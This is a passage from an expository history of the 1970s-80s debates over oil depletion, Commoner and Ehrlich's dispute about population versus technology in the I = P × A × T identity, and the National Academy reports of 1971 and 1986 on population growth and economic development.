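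The ceiling also limits what oil is worth today. If a backstop costs $40 a barrel more than pumping oil, and the oil will last 56 years, the value of a barrel in the ground doubles four times at 5 percent interest, so it must start at $40 divided by 16, or $2.50. At 10 percent it doubles about eight times and starts at only 16 cents. Oil can therefore be cheap now and still run out eventually, provided that the backstop arrives.

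Breeder reactors did not come into large-scale use. The United States abandoned its demonstration plant in 1983, and France closed its largest breeder in the 1990s. Hubbert had also counted on breeders in 1956. Oil from sources once too difficult to use, and more recently solar and wind power, have supplied some of the energy that both men expected from breeders.

In a lecture to the American Economic Association, published in 1974, Solow asked what would happen without a backstop technology. His answer depended on how well other inputs could replace the resource. If every unit of output requires some minimum amount of the resource, a finite stock can support only a finite total output, and production must eventually fall to zero. Solow said catastrophe would be unavoidable if the economy was already close to that minimum. If machines and labor can easily replace the resource, running out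 of it is not a catastrophe. He thought the limited evidence pointed toward easy substitution.

For the middle case, Solow used a Cobb-Douglas equation like Nordhaus's. He found that with a constant population and no technical progress, people can maintain their standard of living forever if capital's share of income is larger than the resource's share.

Suppose a society starts with one unit of capital and adds another every year. If capital's share is twice the resource's, as in Nordhaus's figures, doubling capital lets the society produce the same output with a quarter of the resource. Yearly resource use is then 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The total never reaches 1.65, so a finite stock can last forever. If the two shares are equal, yearly use is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. That total grows without limit, so any finite stock eventually runs out.

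Solow worried that private owners might discount the future too heavily and use resources too quickly, and he wanted governments to publish information about reserves, technology and demand. He and Nordhaus accepted that the stock was finite and expected prices, substitutes and some public policy to manage the scarcity. Adelman thought the size of the stock was unknowable and irrelevant. Julian Simon, who bet Ehrlich in 1980 that metals would become cheaper, went further and denied that resources were finite in any economic sense. Critics who called all four economists cornucopians overlooked these disagreements.

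### Georgescu-Roegen and Daly

A few economists took the depletion side. Georgescu-Roegen of Vanderbilt University made his case in *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* in 1971, the year the American Economic Association named him a distinguished fellow. He argued that production turns concentrated, useful energy and materials into dispersed waste. People can recycle some of the materials, but they cannot reuse the energy from coal they have burned. The machines meant to replace resources are themselves made from resources and need energy to run.

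His argument applies to Solow's sum, in which a new unit of capital appears every year without using any of the resource. If each machine requires a fixed minimum of steel and fuel, resource use cannot fall to 1/100 and then 1/10,000 of its initial level while machines continue to accumulate.

Herman Daly, a former student of Georgescu-Roegen, proposed a "steady state" economy with constant stocks of people and goods. In *Steady-State Economics* (1977) he suggested that the government auction a limited number of rights to extract each resource. The total would be a political decision, and prices would ration the resource within that limit. Georgescu-Roegen defended *The Limits to Growth* against his fellow economists, but he did not think a steady state would prevent depletion permanently, because an economy that has stopped growing still uses up its stock of resources.

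Daly later compared Solow's equation to a recipe for baking a cake with only a cook and a kitchen. Joseph Stiglitz, who had built similar models, replied in 1997 that economists used them to think about the next fifty or sixty years and did not take their infinite time horizon literally. That defense is reasonable, but it requires giving up the claim that capital can replace resources forever. Over a few decades, the more practical question is whether one energy source can replace another, and the physical laws that Georgescu-Roegen cited cannot be used to answer it.

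### Two American peaks

American oil production peaked in 1970, as Hubbert had forecast in 1956 using his larger estimate of total recoverable oil. It then fell from 3.5 billion barrels a year to 1.8 billion in 2008, according to *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory* (Deming 2023). The forecast was an impressive success, and even Deming, a geophysicist hostile to Hubbert, concedes that it made Hubbert look like a prophet.

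Companies then learned to combine horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks dense rock to release the oil inside. Production passed its old peak in 2018 and averaged more than 13 million barrels a day in both 2024 and 2025, or nearly 5 billion a year. By 2021 the country had produced 239 billion barrels in all, 39 billion more than Hubbert's larger total.

Deming unfairly calls that larger total Hubbert's absolute upper limit. Hubbert used it to test how far an error would move the peak, and his estimates covered only oil recoverable by the methods of the time. *Oil & Gas Journal* suggests in his defense that he meant conventional onshore oil, but his 150 billion barrels included about 20 billion offshore.

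Deming's better criticism concerns two states that Hubbert discussed in 1956. Output in Illinois had peaked early in the twentieth century, declined for about 25 years and then reached a much higher peak in 1940, after companies began exploring with seismographs. Ohio's output had peaked in the 1890s and slowly declined. Hubbert drew the national curve as if the country would follow Ohio, but national output eventually recovered to a higher peak, as it had in Illinois. Even Ohio produced more oil in 2019 than in the 1890s. Hubbert's method predicted how existing technology would exhaust existing kinds of fields, but it could not predict when a new technology would start another cycle of production.

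Hubbert's forecast for world oil production was less accurate than his forecast for the United States. The world produced about 25 billion barrels of crude in 2000, twice the peak he had predicted, and now produces about 30 billion a year. He later forecast a peak of 40 billion barrels in about 1995, but production neither reached that level nor peaked then.

### The price fall of 1986

Economists who thought oil was plentiful disagreed about how long the cartel would last. In March 1974 Milton Friedman wrote in *Newsweek* that the Arab producers could not keep crude at $10 a barrel for long, even by cutting their output to zero, and that their cartel would collapse before output fell that far. The price stayed above $10 and rose to more than $30 after the Iranian revolution of 1979. Adelman was more accurate, saying in 1975 that "the cartel will not soon disappear" and that he expected further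 price increases.

By about 1980 most forecasters, including many economists, expected the real price of oil to keep rising for the rest of the century. Even people who saw no physical shortage advised planning for expensive energy. The article *Is there an oil glut, not an oil shortage* recommended this even though it described "a natural glut but an artificial shortage".

High prices were already undermining these forecasts. Drivers bought smaller cars, power stations switched to other fuels, and producers outside OPEC expanded. Saudi Arabia tried to support the price by cutting its output from about 10 million barrels a day in 1980 to about 3.4 million in 1985. When it gave up and began to win back customers, crude fell from about $27 a barrel at the end of 1985 to near $10 the following summer. The economist Hillard Huntington later examined price forecasts made in 1980. He traced most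 of the error up to 1986 to wrong assumptions about economic growth and about oil supply outside OPEC.

The CIA had predicted that importers would want 47 to 51 million barrels a day from OPEC in 1985, but OPEC produced about 16 million. The Soviet Union was still a major exporter, and its output did not fall steeply until the end of the decade. The Meadows team's assumption that oil use would grow 3.9 percent a year was also wrong. At that rate the world would have used about 280 million barrels a day in 2020, roughly three times the actual figure. Oil lasted longer than the table in *The Limits to Growth* implied partly because companies found more of it and partly because people wanted much less than the trend suggested.

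The economists were more accurate about how people would respond to high prices than about the price itself. Adelman's general rule about minerals suggested that oil would become cheap again, but it did not. Crude averaged about $80 a barrel in 2024, three to four times the 1972 price after inflation. Adelman regarded oil after 1970 as the exception to his rule, and in *Real Oil Problem*, written in 2004, he still blamed OPEC. But much of the new American oil comes from wells that cost far more to drill than Saudi ones, so part of the current price reflects the expense of replacing reserves.

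## Commoner and Ehrlich on population and technology

Most of the economists who argued about oil doubted that a catastrophe was coming. The biologists Barry Commoner, of Washington University in St. Louis, and Paul Ehrlich, who had written *The Population Bomb*, thought the United States was heading for one, but they disagreed about the cause. Ehrlich stressed population growth, while Commoner blamed the products and methods that American industry had adopted since the Second World War.

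On 17 November 1970, Commoner and Ehrlich both presented their views to a presidential commission on population. Ehrlich and the physicist John Holdren then turned their paper into an article for *Science*.

### Ehrlich and Holdren's case

Ehrlich and Holdren (1971), in *Impact of Population Growth*, set out to refute the idea that population growth contributed little to America's environmental problems. They wrote the total damage as

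I = P × F

where P is population and F is the damage per person. Their main claim was that F itself rises as population grows, so that 1 percent more people do more than 1 percent more damage.

One reason they gave was that a larger population uses up the best ores and the nearest water, and then needs more energy per person to obtain poorer or more distant supplies. Another was that damage can have thresholds. A lake might break down the sewage of 500 people without harm but become polluted when five more arrive.

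Cleaning up becomes more expensive too. Ordinary sewage treatment in a large plant cost about 8 cents per thousand gallons, while the advanced treatment needed for reuse cost two to four times as much. If population doubles and a river can take no more waste, the waste each person adds to it has to be cut in half. Ehrlich and Holdren reckoned that this would typically double the cost per person and so quadruple the total. These examples show that damage can grow faster than population, but not that it generally does, and the article contained no measurement for the country as a whole.

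Ehrlich and Holdren also disputed the use of electricity consumption to measure population's effect. The demographer Ansley Coale had pointed out that the American population had grown by half since 1940, while electricity use per person had multiplied several times. They replied that much of this rise was a shift from other forms of energy to electricity, whose share of American energy use rose from 12 percent in 1940 to 22 percent by about 1970. Between 1940 and 1969, total electricity use rose 760 percent, total energy use rose 140 percent, and population rose 53 percent. Dividing 53 by 140 gave population a 38 percent share of the increase in energy use. By contrast, Resources for the Future's *A Disposable Feast* attributed only 10 percent of the growth in electricity generation to population.

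### Commoner's figures

Commoner, Michael Corr and Paul Stamler published their analysis as "The Causes of Pollution" in the magazine *Environment* in 1971. That October, Commoner brought the argument to a wide readership in his book *The Closing Circle*. According to EBSCO's *Commoner Publishes The Closing Circle*, the book treated the profit motive as a main driver of environmental damage. He presented the numbers again in a February 1972 paper included in the Joint Economic Committee's *Resource Scarcity, Economic Growth, and the Environment* (1974), a volume of congressional hearings.

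The American population grew by 42 percent between 1946 and 1968, and national product per person by 59 percent. The pollutants Commoner selected increased by 267 to 1,845 percent. For each pollutant, he calculated how many times larger the population had become, how much more of the product each person used, and how much more pollutant came with each unit of the product. Multiplying the last three columns gives the total, apart from rounding.

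| Pollutant | Total | Population | Use per person | Pollutant per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phosphorus from detergents, 1946–68 | × 19.5 | × 1.42 | unchanged | × 13.7 |
| Nitrogen fertilizer, 1949–68 | × 7.5 | × 1.34 | × 1.11 | × 5.05 |
| Nitrogen oxides from cars, 1946–67 | × 7.3 | × 1.41 | × 2.00 | × 2.53 |
| Beer bottles, 1950–67 | × 7.0 | × 1.30 | × 1.05 | × 5.08 |
| Lead from gasoline, 1946–67 | × 5.2 | × 1.41 | × 2.00 | × 1.83 |
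| Synthetic pesticides, 1950–67 | × 3.7 | × 1.30 | × 1.05 | × 2.68 |

Americans drank 5 percent more beer per person in 1967 than in 1950, and the population had grown by 30 percent, but they used seven times as many beer bottles because brewers had switched to nonreturnable ones. Commoner found the same pattern in much of the economy. People ate and wore about as much as before, but detergent had replaced soap, nylon had replaced cotton, and trucks had taken freight from the railroads. He believed companies had made these changes because they were profitable.

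Commoner did not conclude that technology was harmful in itself. In Resources for the Future's *Ecology and Technology*, he proposed pipelines to carry treated city sewage back to farmland, where it would replace fertilizer. He pointed out that industry loses very little gold because gold is valuable, and that it could learn to be as careful with mercury. He thought that much of the country's postwar technology would have to be rebuilt, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

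### I = P × A × T

Commoner's calculation split Ehrlich and Holdren's F, the damage per person, into two parts:

pollution = population × (goods ÷ population) × (pollution ÷ goods)

Population and goods cancel out on the right-hand side, so the equation is true by definition. Ehrlich and Holdren also came to use a three-factor version, which became known as I = P × A × T, or impact equals population times affluence times technology. The third factor came out of their dispute with Commoner. The *Science* article has only the two-factor form, although Legal Planet's *Barry Commoner’s Instructive Errors* (2012) traces the identity to it.

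Both sides could accept the identity and still disagree about population's share, because there are several ways to calculate that share. Suppose a country's population rises 42 percent while its pollution triples. Pollution per person has then grown by a factor of 3 ÷ 1.42, or about 2.11.

Pollution has gone up by 200 percent and population by 42 percent, so by simple percentages population's share of the increase is 42 ÷ 200, or 21 percent. The same method gives the 111 percent rise in pollution per person a share of 56 percent. The remaining 23 percent comes from the additional people polluting at the new, higher rate, so it belongs to both factors.

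Taking logarithms divides this remainder between population and pollution per person, because it turns multiplication into addition. The natural logarithm of 1.42 is 0.35, about 32 percent of the natural logarithm of 3, which is 1.10. Population therefore accounts for about 32 percent and pollution per person for the other 68 percent.

A third method is to calculate how much pollution would have risen if the population had not grown. The increase would have been 111 percent instead of 200 percent, so by this method population growth was responsible for 89 of the 200 percentage points, or 44 percent of the increase.

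Each of these answers is valid. The 21 percent is the effect of population growth if nothing else had changed, and the 44 percent is its effect given that everything else did. Logarithms give a figure in between. A writer can therefore make population look more or less important by choosing a different method, without altering any data.

Each side published figures calculated with the method less favorable to its own case. Commoner put population's share of the increase in his six pollutants at 12 to 20 percent. Those figures are consistent with a logarithmic calculation, whereas simple percentages would have given him 2 to 11 percent. Ehrlich and Holdren used simple percentages to calculate population's share of the increase in energy use and got 38 percent, but logarithms would have given them 49 percent.

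### The exchange of 1972

In May 1972 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published "One-Dimensional Ecology", Ehrlich and Holdren's critique of *The Closing Circle*, with a reply from Commoner.

Ehrlich and Holdren objected that Commoner treated population, affluence and technology as competing causes when they multiply one another. By Commoner's own figures, lead emissions rose by 415 percent but would have risen by only 266 percent if the population had stayed at its 1946 level, so population growth accounts for more than a third of the increase. But Commoner's identity already multiplied the factors, and even for lead, population grew less than driving per person or lead per mile.

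The argument about F was harder for Commoner to answer. According to Ehrlich and Holdren, he had accepted in his testimony that diminishing returns and thresholds exist, but had dismissed them as negligible because they could not explain the whole increase in damage per person. Ehrlich and Holdren were right to call this unwarranted, since effects too small to explain the whole increase may still explain a good part of it.

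They also disputed Commoner's choice of pollutants and starting date. Detergents and synthetic pesticides hardly existed before the war. When a product starts from almost nothing, its growth is enormous by any measure, and population's share of that growth inevitably looks tiny. Phosphorus in detergents multiplied nearly twentyfold from 1946 to 1968, while total phosphorus in city sewage, which is what reaches the rivers, grew about sevenfold between 1940 and 1970. Calculated with logarithms, population's share rises from about 12 percent to just over 20 percent when the sewage figure and its dates are used.

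Commoner chose 1946 as his starting point because most American pollution problems had appeared since the war, and he wanted to know what had caused them. That is a sensible way to study those problems but a poor basis for conclusions about environmental damage in general. In *Science*, Ehrlich and Holdren had cited a 1970 study that named four kinds of pollution as global threats. Three of them came from older technologies that had simply grown in scale, and one of these three was carbon dioxide and dust in the atmosphere. Commoner's list did not include carbon dioxide. The closest measure in either side's figures is total energy use, for which population's share was between a third and a half.

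The last disagreement was about whether technology depends on population. Ehrlich and Holdren argued that industry had developed the new products partly to meet the needs of more people. If so, population growth was responsible for some of the damage that Commoner attributed to technology. They added that people had been ruining land before 1940, from the salt-damaged fields of Mesopotamia to the American dust bowl.

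Commoner had good evidence against this for American farming. Harvested acreage had fallen by about 16 percent since 1945, largely because the government limited production to keep prices up, so a shortage of land had not forced farmers to use more fertilizer. In Illinois, raising the nitrogen applied to corn from about 90 to 150 pounds per acre increased the crop by only 15 to 20 percent, and much of the excess nitrogen washed into the rivers. He calculated that farmers could produce as much food by returning to the lower rate and farming the idle land again. His other examples were similar. The United States, for instance, exported more than enough animal fat to replace its detergents with soap.

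This evidence is specific to a country with farmland to spare. In much of Asia, farmers who had no more land to plow needed fertilizer to feed a growing population, so Ehrlich and Holdren's argument is much stronger there.

### Commoner and The Limits to Growth

Commoner made a similar criticism of the Meadows team in a 1973 paper that the Joint Economic Committee also printed. As he read World3, population growth raises the demand for food, food production raises the use of fertilizer, and fertilizer pollutes. In the American data, fertilizer use grew exponentially while food per person stayed almost level. The modelers had therefore treated growth caused by a change in farming methods as the result of rising demand.

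His best example was lead. Sales of leaded gasoline additives fell between 1958 and 1962 because American manufacturers had brought out compact cars, which needed less lead, to compete with imports. The cars soon grew larger again, but the interruption had set back the growth of lead pollution by eight to ten years, a delay that no model tying pollution to population and output would have shown.

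Kneese and Ridker had complained that the model left out improvements in technology, while Commoner objected that it left out the ways technology was getting worse. He thought the omission had political effects, since nobody could use a model without profits or prices to argue for changing the economic system. He also declined to blame the energy crisis on limits to growth, telling Congress in December 1973 that the country was finding less oil because companies had cut their exploration by about half since 1957.

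### Coercion and the charge of secrecy

The two diagnoses implied different policies. If population was the main cause, governments had to reduce births. In *The Population Bomb* Ehrlich had called for population control in the United States through incentives and penalties, and "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail." Commoner supported couples who chose to limit their own families. He thought population control by the state always involved some repression, and its burden would fall mostly on the poor. Governments in poor countries soon made similar objections.

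Ehrlich and Holdren thought delay was the greater threat to freedom. They argued that population responds more slowly than anything else, so a country that put off dealing with it would be considering "desperate and repressive measures" twenty years later. They considered population control necessary but insufficient, and also called for cleaner technology and a fairer distribution of wealth.

The Commission on Population Growth and the American Future, which had heard both sides, published its report, *Population and the American Future*, in 1972. It favored a gradual end to population growth by voluntary means and found no convincing economic argument for further growth. In Resources for the Future's *Toward a Better Life*, Ronald Ridker, who directed a study for the commission, presented smaller families as a way to gain time. American birth rates fell below the replacement level in 1972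 without compulsion.

Science for the People's radical critique, *Ecology for the People*, accused Ehrlich and Commoner of sharing the same misconceptions. It treated population, affluence and bad technology as symptoms of deeper economic forces. This was somewhat unfair to Commoner, who had himself blamed the pursuit of profit.

Commoner also charged that Ehrlich had wanted to keep their dispute private. Ehrlich and Holdren worried that a public quarrel over which factor mattered most would set back the environmental cause, and they circulated their critique among colleagues. Altronovecento's *Un’ecologia unidimensionale*, an Italian article of July 1972 that takes their side, describes the critique as a mimeographed paper of twenty pages with sixty notes. But they had criticized Commoner by name in *Science* more than a year before the *Bulletin* exchange, so they were hardly hiding the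 disagreement. Asking an ally not to argue in public is also much milder than trying to silence him. By August 1972, Science News was covering the dispute in *Beyond the Ehrlich-Commoner Dispute*.

The quarrel with Ehrlich probably did Commoner some harm. Howard, reviewing Michael Egan's biography of Commoner, calls the quarrel damaging and lists it among the setbacks of this part of Commoner's career.

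### What later statistics can and cannot settle

Ehrlich and Holdren's claim that damage grows faster than population can be tested, but the identity is no use for this, because it assumes that 1 percent more people always means 1 percent more impact. In the 1990s the sociologists Thomas Dietz and Eugene Rosa replaced it with an equation that researchers can fit to data:

I = a × Pᵇ × Aᶜ × Tᵈ

The exponent b measures how strongly impact responds to population. If b is 1, 10 percent more people produce 10 percent more pollution. If b is 1.2, they produce about 12 percent more, the kind of disproportionate increase Ehrlich and Holdren would have expected.

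In a 1997 study, Dietz and Rosa applied the equation to carbon dioxide emissions in 111 countries. Emissions rose roughly in line with population, and somewhat faster in the most populous countries. In a 2004 study of 86 countries over more than two decades, the economists Matthew Cole and Eric Neumayer found that carbon dioxide emissions rose in proportion to population. For sulfur dioxide, additional people had a greater effect in countries with large populations. Population therefore matters more for carbon dioxide than Commoner's six pollutants would suggest, but the evidence gives only patchy support to the view that its effect is generally more than proportional.

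In Commoner's examples, changes in technology increased the pollution from each unit of goods. By contrast, the world now emits less carbon dioxide per dollar of output than it used to, though total emissions have more than doubled since 1970. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported in 2022 that rising incomes and population growth had been the strongest drivers of fossil-fuel emissions over the previous decade, and that efficiency gains had offset only part of their effect.

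These studies cannot show who was right about causes. Researchers rarely have a direct measure of technology, so they often label as technology whatever population and income don't explain, including prices, laws, climate and the layout of cities. Commoner had this problem too. Driving per person had doubled, which counted as affluence in his identity, but he suspected that much of it was commuting from the new suburbs and had little to do with people being better off.

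Holding technology constant creates another difficulty. If population growth leads farmers to use more fertilizer, a study that controls for fertilizer use removes part of the effect it is meant to measure. If population growth encourages inventions that save fuel, the same procedure makes population look more harmful than it is. Commoner and Ehrlich disagreed about the relationship between population and technology, which the equation takes as given.

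A factor's share of past growth also does not show how much difference changing it would make. Calculated with logarithms, technology accounted for only 37 percent of the rise in lead emissions from American cars. But emissions are the product of several factors, so they fall to zero if any one factor does. The United States took lead out of gasoline between the 1970s and 1996, and lead emissions fell by more than 95 percent while the population kept growing. Changing the technology, as Commoner recommended, worked far better in this case than his own figures implied. It has worked less well for nitrogen fertilizer, his favorite example, since American farmers now use nearly twice as much as they did in 1968.

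Legal Planet also argues that nobody can reliably sort technologies into good and bad ones in advance. Chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 to replace toxic or flammable refrigerants, and everyone believed the new chemicals were harmless until researchers discovered that they destroy ozone. Commoner opposed nuclear power, which many environmentalists now support because of climate change. Ehrlich and Holdren made a similar point in 1971, noting that the first smog-control devices for cars cut some pollutants but increased nitrogen oxides.

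## Demographers and the National Academy reports of 1971 and 1986

Around 1970 most demographers thought that rapid population growth was keeping poor countries poorer than they needed to be, and many wanted governments to help lower birth rates. Few expected famine on Ehrlich's scale or the collapse described in *The Limits to Growth*. In 1971 the US National Academy of Sciences endorsed their concern about population growth. In *Population Growth and Economic Development* (1986), a panel writing for the National Research Council, the Academy's research arm, gave a much smaller estimate of the harm.

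### Coale and Hoover on India

The economic argument behind the demographers' concern came from *Population Growth and Economic Development in Low-Income Countries*, a 1958 book by the Princeton demographer Ansley Coale and the economist Edgar Hoover. Hagen (1959) reviewed it and called it the first comprehensive survey of the subject by competent scholars. India had 384 million people in 1956, and Coale and Hoover expected its death rate to fall whatever happened to births. They projected that the population would reach 775 million by 1986 if women went on having children at the same rate, or about 590 million if fertility fell steadily to half its 1956 level.

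Most of the additional people in the larger population are children, who need food and schooling for about fifteen years before they add much to output. Their parents spend more and save less, so the country invests less. It also has to put a larger share of this smaller investment into schools, clinics and housing, which raise output slowly. When the children start work, each has less equipment to use.

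That last effect depends on how much capital a country needs to produce one unit of yearly output. Coale and Hoover put the ratio at about 3 for India. If the labor force grows by 2.5 percent a year, the country must invest 7.5 percent of its output (2.5 × 3) to give new workers as much capital as existing ones have. At 1 percent growth, 3 percent is enough. A country that invests 10 percent of its output therefore has 2.5 percent left to increase capital per worker at the faster growth rate, and 7 percent at the slower one.

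Coale and Hoover calculated that India's income per consumer would rise over the thirty years by 38 percent with high fertility and by 95 percent with falling fertility. Even total output would be higher with falling fertility, despite the smaller population. Indians became richer in both projections, so the calculations implied that high fertility would slow growth, but not that it would cause a collapse.

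Hagen noticed two advantages of faster population growth that the book had left out. A machine produces somewhat more when more people work with it, and planners make fewer mistakes when much of their investment repeats earlier projects. He thought neither would matter much within thirty years because the labor force would still be nearly the same size under faster or slower growth.

India's population in 1986 was close to the higher projection, and income per head had risen by roughly half, not far above what Coale and Hoover expected with that population growth. They were wrong about food. They thought that even if production doubled by 1981, it would fall short of demand and India would have to pay for imports, but by then new varieties of wheat and rice had made the country nearly self-sufficient in grain.

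Mexico, which Coale and Hoover had used to check that their argument held in a country with land to spare, was more awkward for the theory. Over the next twenty years its population grew faster than almost any other, and its income per head also grew quickly. In *Crecimiento de la población*, Coale (1978) explained that the aim had been to find out how differently the country would develop under opposite population trends. Mexico's success does not refute such a claim, since its income might have grown faster still with fewer births. But the claim is hard to test on a single country, because nobody can observe what would have happened with fewer births.

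### From a model to an orthodoxy

India had started the first national family planning program in 1952 on commonsense grounds, and Coale and Hoover gave other governments and aid agencies an economic reason to follow. An Academy panel took up the subject in 1963. The National Academies' *World Population Problems*, part of the panel's report, pointed out that the world's population was growing by about 2 percent a year, enough to double it every 35 years, and that the rate was still rising. The panel's recommendations, in the National Academies' *Summary Statement*, were about research, including trials of contraceptive methods and studies of how acceptable different societies found them.

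Around 1960, economists and demographers mostly regarded scarce resources as a drag on growth and left it to others to warn more strongly that resources would run out. Both views had support within the Academy. *U.S. Population Growth and Family Planning*, a review of the American debate, quotes the Academy's Committee on Resources and Man, whose members included the oil forecaster Hubbert, as finding that "true shortages exist or threaten for many substances".

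### The 1971 report

The National Academy of Sciences' *Rapid population growth* (1971) came out in two volumes, the first containing a summary and recommendations and the second research papers. The US Agency for International Development (AID), which was paying for family planning programs abroad, supported the study. Roger Revelle, an oceanographer who ran Harvard's center for population studies, chaired the committee. The summary recommended that governments act to lower birth rates. According to the National Academies' 1986 panel, the report was most notable for considering human capital, meaning people's health, schooling and skills, whereas Coale and Hoover had concentrated on physical capital.

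In a passage that the later panel quotes, the 1971 summary argued that a fall in the birth rate of developing countries from 40 per thousand to 30 could by itself raise the growth of income per head by a third, so that income per head would double in 18 years instead of slightly more than 25. The calculation adds a full percentage point to the growth of income per head for each point taken off population growth. This assumes that total output would be the same with or without the additional people, which is reasonable while they are children but doubtful once they are old enough to work.

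Simon later complained that the summary was gloomier than the research papers behind it. One of those papers, by the economist Harvey Leibenstein, gives him some support. Leibenstein argued that young workers usually have more education than the ones retiring, so a country's labor force improves faster when more young people enter it. The 1986 panel accepted this but noted that the advantage is temporary and that no individual gets any more schooling. Two other papers weaken Simon's complaint. Joe Wray linked large families to lower spending on food and health per person, and Gavin Jones calculated what additional pupils would cost school systems.

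The report was also less one-sided than Simon's complaint suggests. It noted that income per head had not generally grown more slowly in countries with faster population growth, and the summary volume stated that institutions shape the effects of population growth. The summary and the papers seem to differ in emphasis.

### Moderates and dissenters

Simon Kuznets, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1971, and Richard Easterlin, another economist of population, each compared countries in 1967 and found no clear relationship between the two growth rates. Neither concluded that rapid population growth was harmless. Kuznets thought its cost could be considerably higher than the usual calculations implied, because a country has to equip new workers with education as well as machines.

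In 1965 the Danish economist Ester Boserup argued that population growth leads people to farm more intensively, reversing Malthus's view that food supply determines population. Where land is plentiful, farmers clear a patch of forest, crop it briefly and leave it to recover for many years. As the population grows, they shorten the rest to a few years of bush or grass, then crop the land every year, and finally take several crops a year. Farmers have even given up the plow and gone back to slash-and-burn when their numbers fell.

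Boserup argued that farmers respond to population growth by working their land more intensively. Her theory explains how crowded countries feed themselves, which simple Malthusian reasoning cannot. It does not imply that crowding makes people richer, because more intensive farming usually takes more hours of work. The National Academies' 1986 panel accepted much of her account with this qualification, but doubted that farmers in Bangladesh, who already used a great deal of labor on their land, could intensify further.

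Donald Bogue, a demographer at the University of Chicago, thought the alarm about population growth was already out of date. In 1967 he predicted that family planning would slow world population growth year by year and bring it close to zero by about 2000. He correctly predicted the slowdown when most people did not, and the growth rate peaked in the late 1960s, but in 2000 the population was still growing by about 1.3 percent a year.

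Frank Notestein, who had helped develop demographic transition theory, wanted population growth to end eventually but opposed the campaigners who demanded zero growth at once. The United States had so many young people that reducing births to the number of deaths would have required couples to average little more than one child for about twenty years. Notestein saw no emergency that could justify the compulsion this would require. McGinnis, reviewing *The Limits to Growth*, had contempt for its method but sympathy for its conclusion, a fairly typical response in the field.

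### The 1972 commission and its model

The Commission on Population Growth and the American Future spent two years on its report, with Charles Westoff, a Princeton demographer, directing the staff. It projected that the US population in 2000 would be 271 million if families averaged two children and 322 million if they averaged three. The actual population was 281 million. The commission expected income per head to be up to 15 percent higher with the smaller families.

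Ridker's group at Resources for the Future used an input-output model to estimate how each path would affect resources and pollution. Such a model tracks how much each industry buys from every other, so a forecast of car production implies forecasts of steel, coal and smoke. The group could then compare the materials the country would need with its likely supplies. Unlike World3, their model did not feed shortages back into investment and deaths, so it could not produce a collapse.

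Resources for the Future reported that slower economic growth would reduce resource use and pollution more than a comparable slowdown in population growth. This finding gave little support to relying on smaller families alone or to predictions of an imminent shortage. Resources' *Population and Natural Resource Adequacy*, which covered the wider world, judged that fossil fuel reserves were quite adequate until 2000 even if demand quadrupled. It expressed less confidence about the environment, partly because nobody had a fully satisfactory way to store reactor waste.

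### The nine questions of 1986

Simon's *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) argued that population growth is good for the economy in the long run, because it stimulates invention, markets and public investment. While this was being debated, AID asked the Academy for another assessment. The panel commissioned 17 background papers and organized its report around nine questions. The panel asked what would happen in a developing country if its government lowered the birth rate and death rates stayed the same.

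| Question | The panel's answer |
|---|---|
| Would slower population growth leave more exhaustible resources per person? | Little or no lasting gain |
| Would it leave more renewable resources per person? | Yes, especially where institutions adapt slowly |
| Would it reduce pollution and environmental damage? | It might give countries more time to act |
| Would it give each worker more capital? | Yes, with a fairly small gain in income |
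| Would lower density hold back innovation and large-scale production? | Not in manufacturing, and in farming probably too little to outweigh the gains |
| Would it improve schooling and health? | Probably, through more spending per child |
| Would it reduce inequality? | Yes, in the long run, unless births fell mainly among the rich |
| Would it ease unemployment and the growth of cities? | Cities would grow more slowly, but unemployment might not fall |
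| Do a couple's childbearing decisions impose costs on others? | They can, for instance through crowded services and overused common land |

The panel departed furthest from *The Limits to Growth* on exhaustible resources. A stock of ore that can supply a hundred billion person-years of use will supply that amount however fast the population grows. Slower growth only means that some of the users live later. The panel answered the objection that later users will have better technology by arguing that rising prices prompt most such inventions, so the inventions will come later if scarcity does.

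The National Academies' panel had good recent examples of people responding to prices. When Zaire, which mined more than half the world's cobalt, cut deliveries by 30 percent, the price tripled and American consumption fell by half. In 1972 forecasters expected the United States to use 160 quadrillion British thermal units of energy in 2000. By 1982 they had lowered the forecast to 95 quadrillion, and actual use was about 99 quadrillion. The panel concluded that concern about population growth and resource exhaustion "has often been exaggerated". But its answer about inventions was too simple. Solar cells became cheap largely because governments in rich countries paid for research and subsidized buyers, partly for environmental reasons. People who reach a given stage of oil depletion later do have a better substitute, and the scarcity of oil is only part of the reason.

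The panel took renewable resources more seriously, because a larger population has less of them per person in every generation. Ten billion people have half as much farmland each as five billion. Robert Evenson found that in northern India, 10 percent more people on the land led to 6.7 percent more output, so output per head fell by about 3 percent. Landless workers lost most, while landowners collected higher rents. Ronald Lee estimated that in preindustrial England, a 10 percent rise in population had cut real wages by 22 percent.

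These losses were not inevitable. Japan in 1880 had only a twentieth as much arable land per farm worker as the United States, yet farm output in both countries grew by 1.6 percent a year over the following century. But in Bangladesh, real farm wages were lower in the 1970s than in the 1830s. Africa had plenty of land, but it was the region where food output per head had fallen, by about 1 percent a year from the early 1960s to 1980. The National Academies' panel put much of the blame on policies such as high crop taxes and overvalued currencies, which rapid population growth probably made worse. The panel worried more about forests and fisheries, because people have no reason to limit their use when nobody controls access.

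The National Research Council's panel used Commoner's three factors to analyze pollution and agreed with him that pollution per unit of output had mattered most in the American cases he examined. It also thought that population trends in developing countries might have only a minor effect on carbon dioxide, since most emissions came from fuel burned in rich countries. That reasoning is now out of date, because developing countries emit more than half of the world's carbon dioxide, though rising incomes account for more of that change than population does.

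### Capital, schools and saving

The fourth question was the one Coale and Hoover had tried to answer, and here the panel relied on a theory of growth that Solow had published in 1956. A country's capital per worker eventually settles at the level its saving can maintain. Saving has to equip new workers, replace worn-out machines and keep up with better technology. With 3 percent for wear and 2 percent for technology, as the panel assumed, that comes to 6 percent a year when the labor force grows by 1 percent and 8 percent when it grows by 3 percent. Capital per unit of output in the faster-growing country is therefore only three-quarters as large (6 ÷ 8). If capital's share of income is 0.3 and labor's is 0.7, relative output per worker is

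(3/4)^(0.3/0.7) ≈ 0.88

The panel put the difference at 13 percent, which is small for two such different populations. After the adjustment, incomes in both countries grow at the same rate. Faster population growth can therefore make some countries poorer without producing a correlation between population growth and income growth, so Kuznets and Easterlin's finding was weaker evidence for complacency than it seemed.

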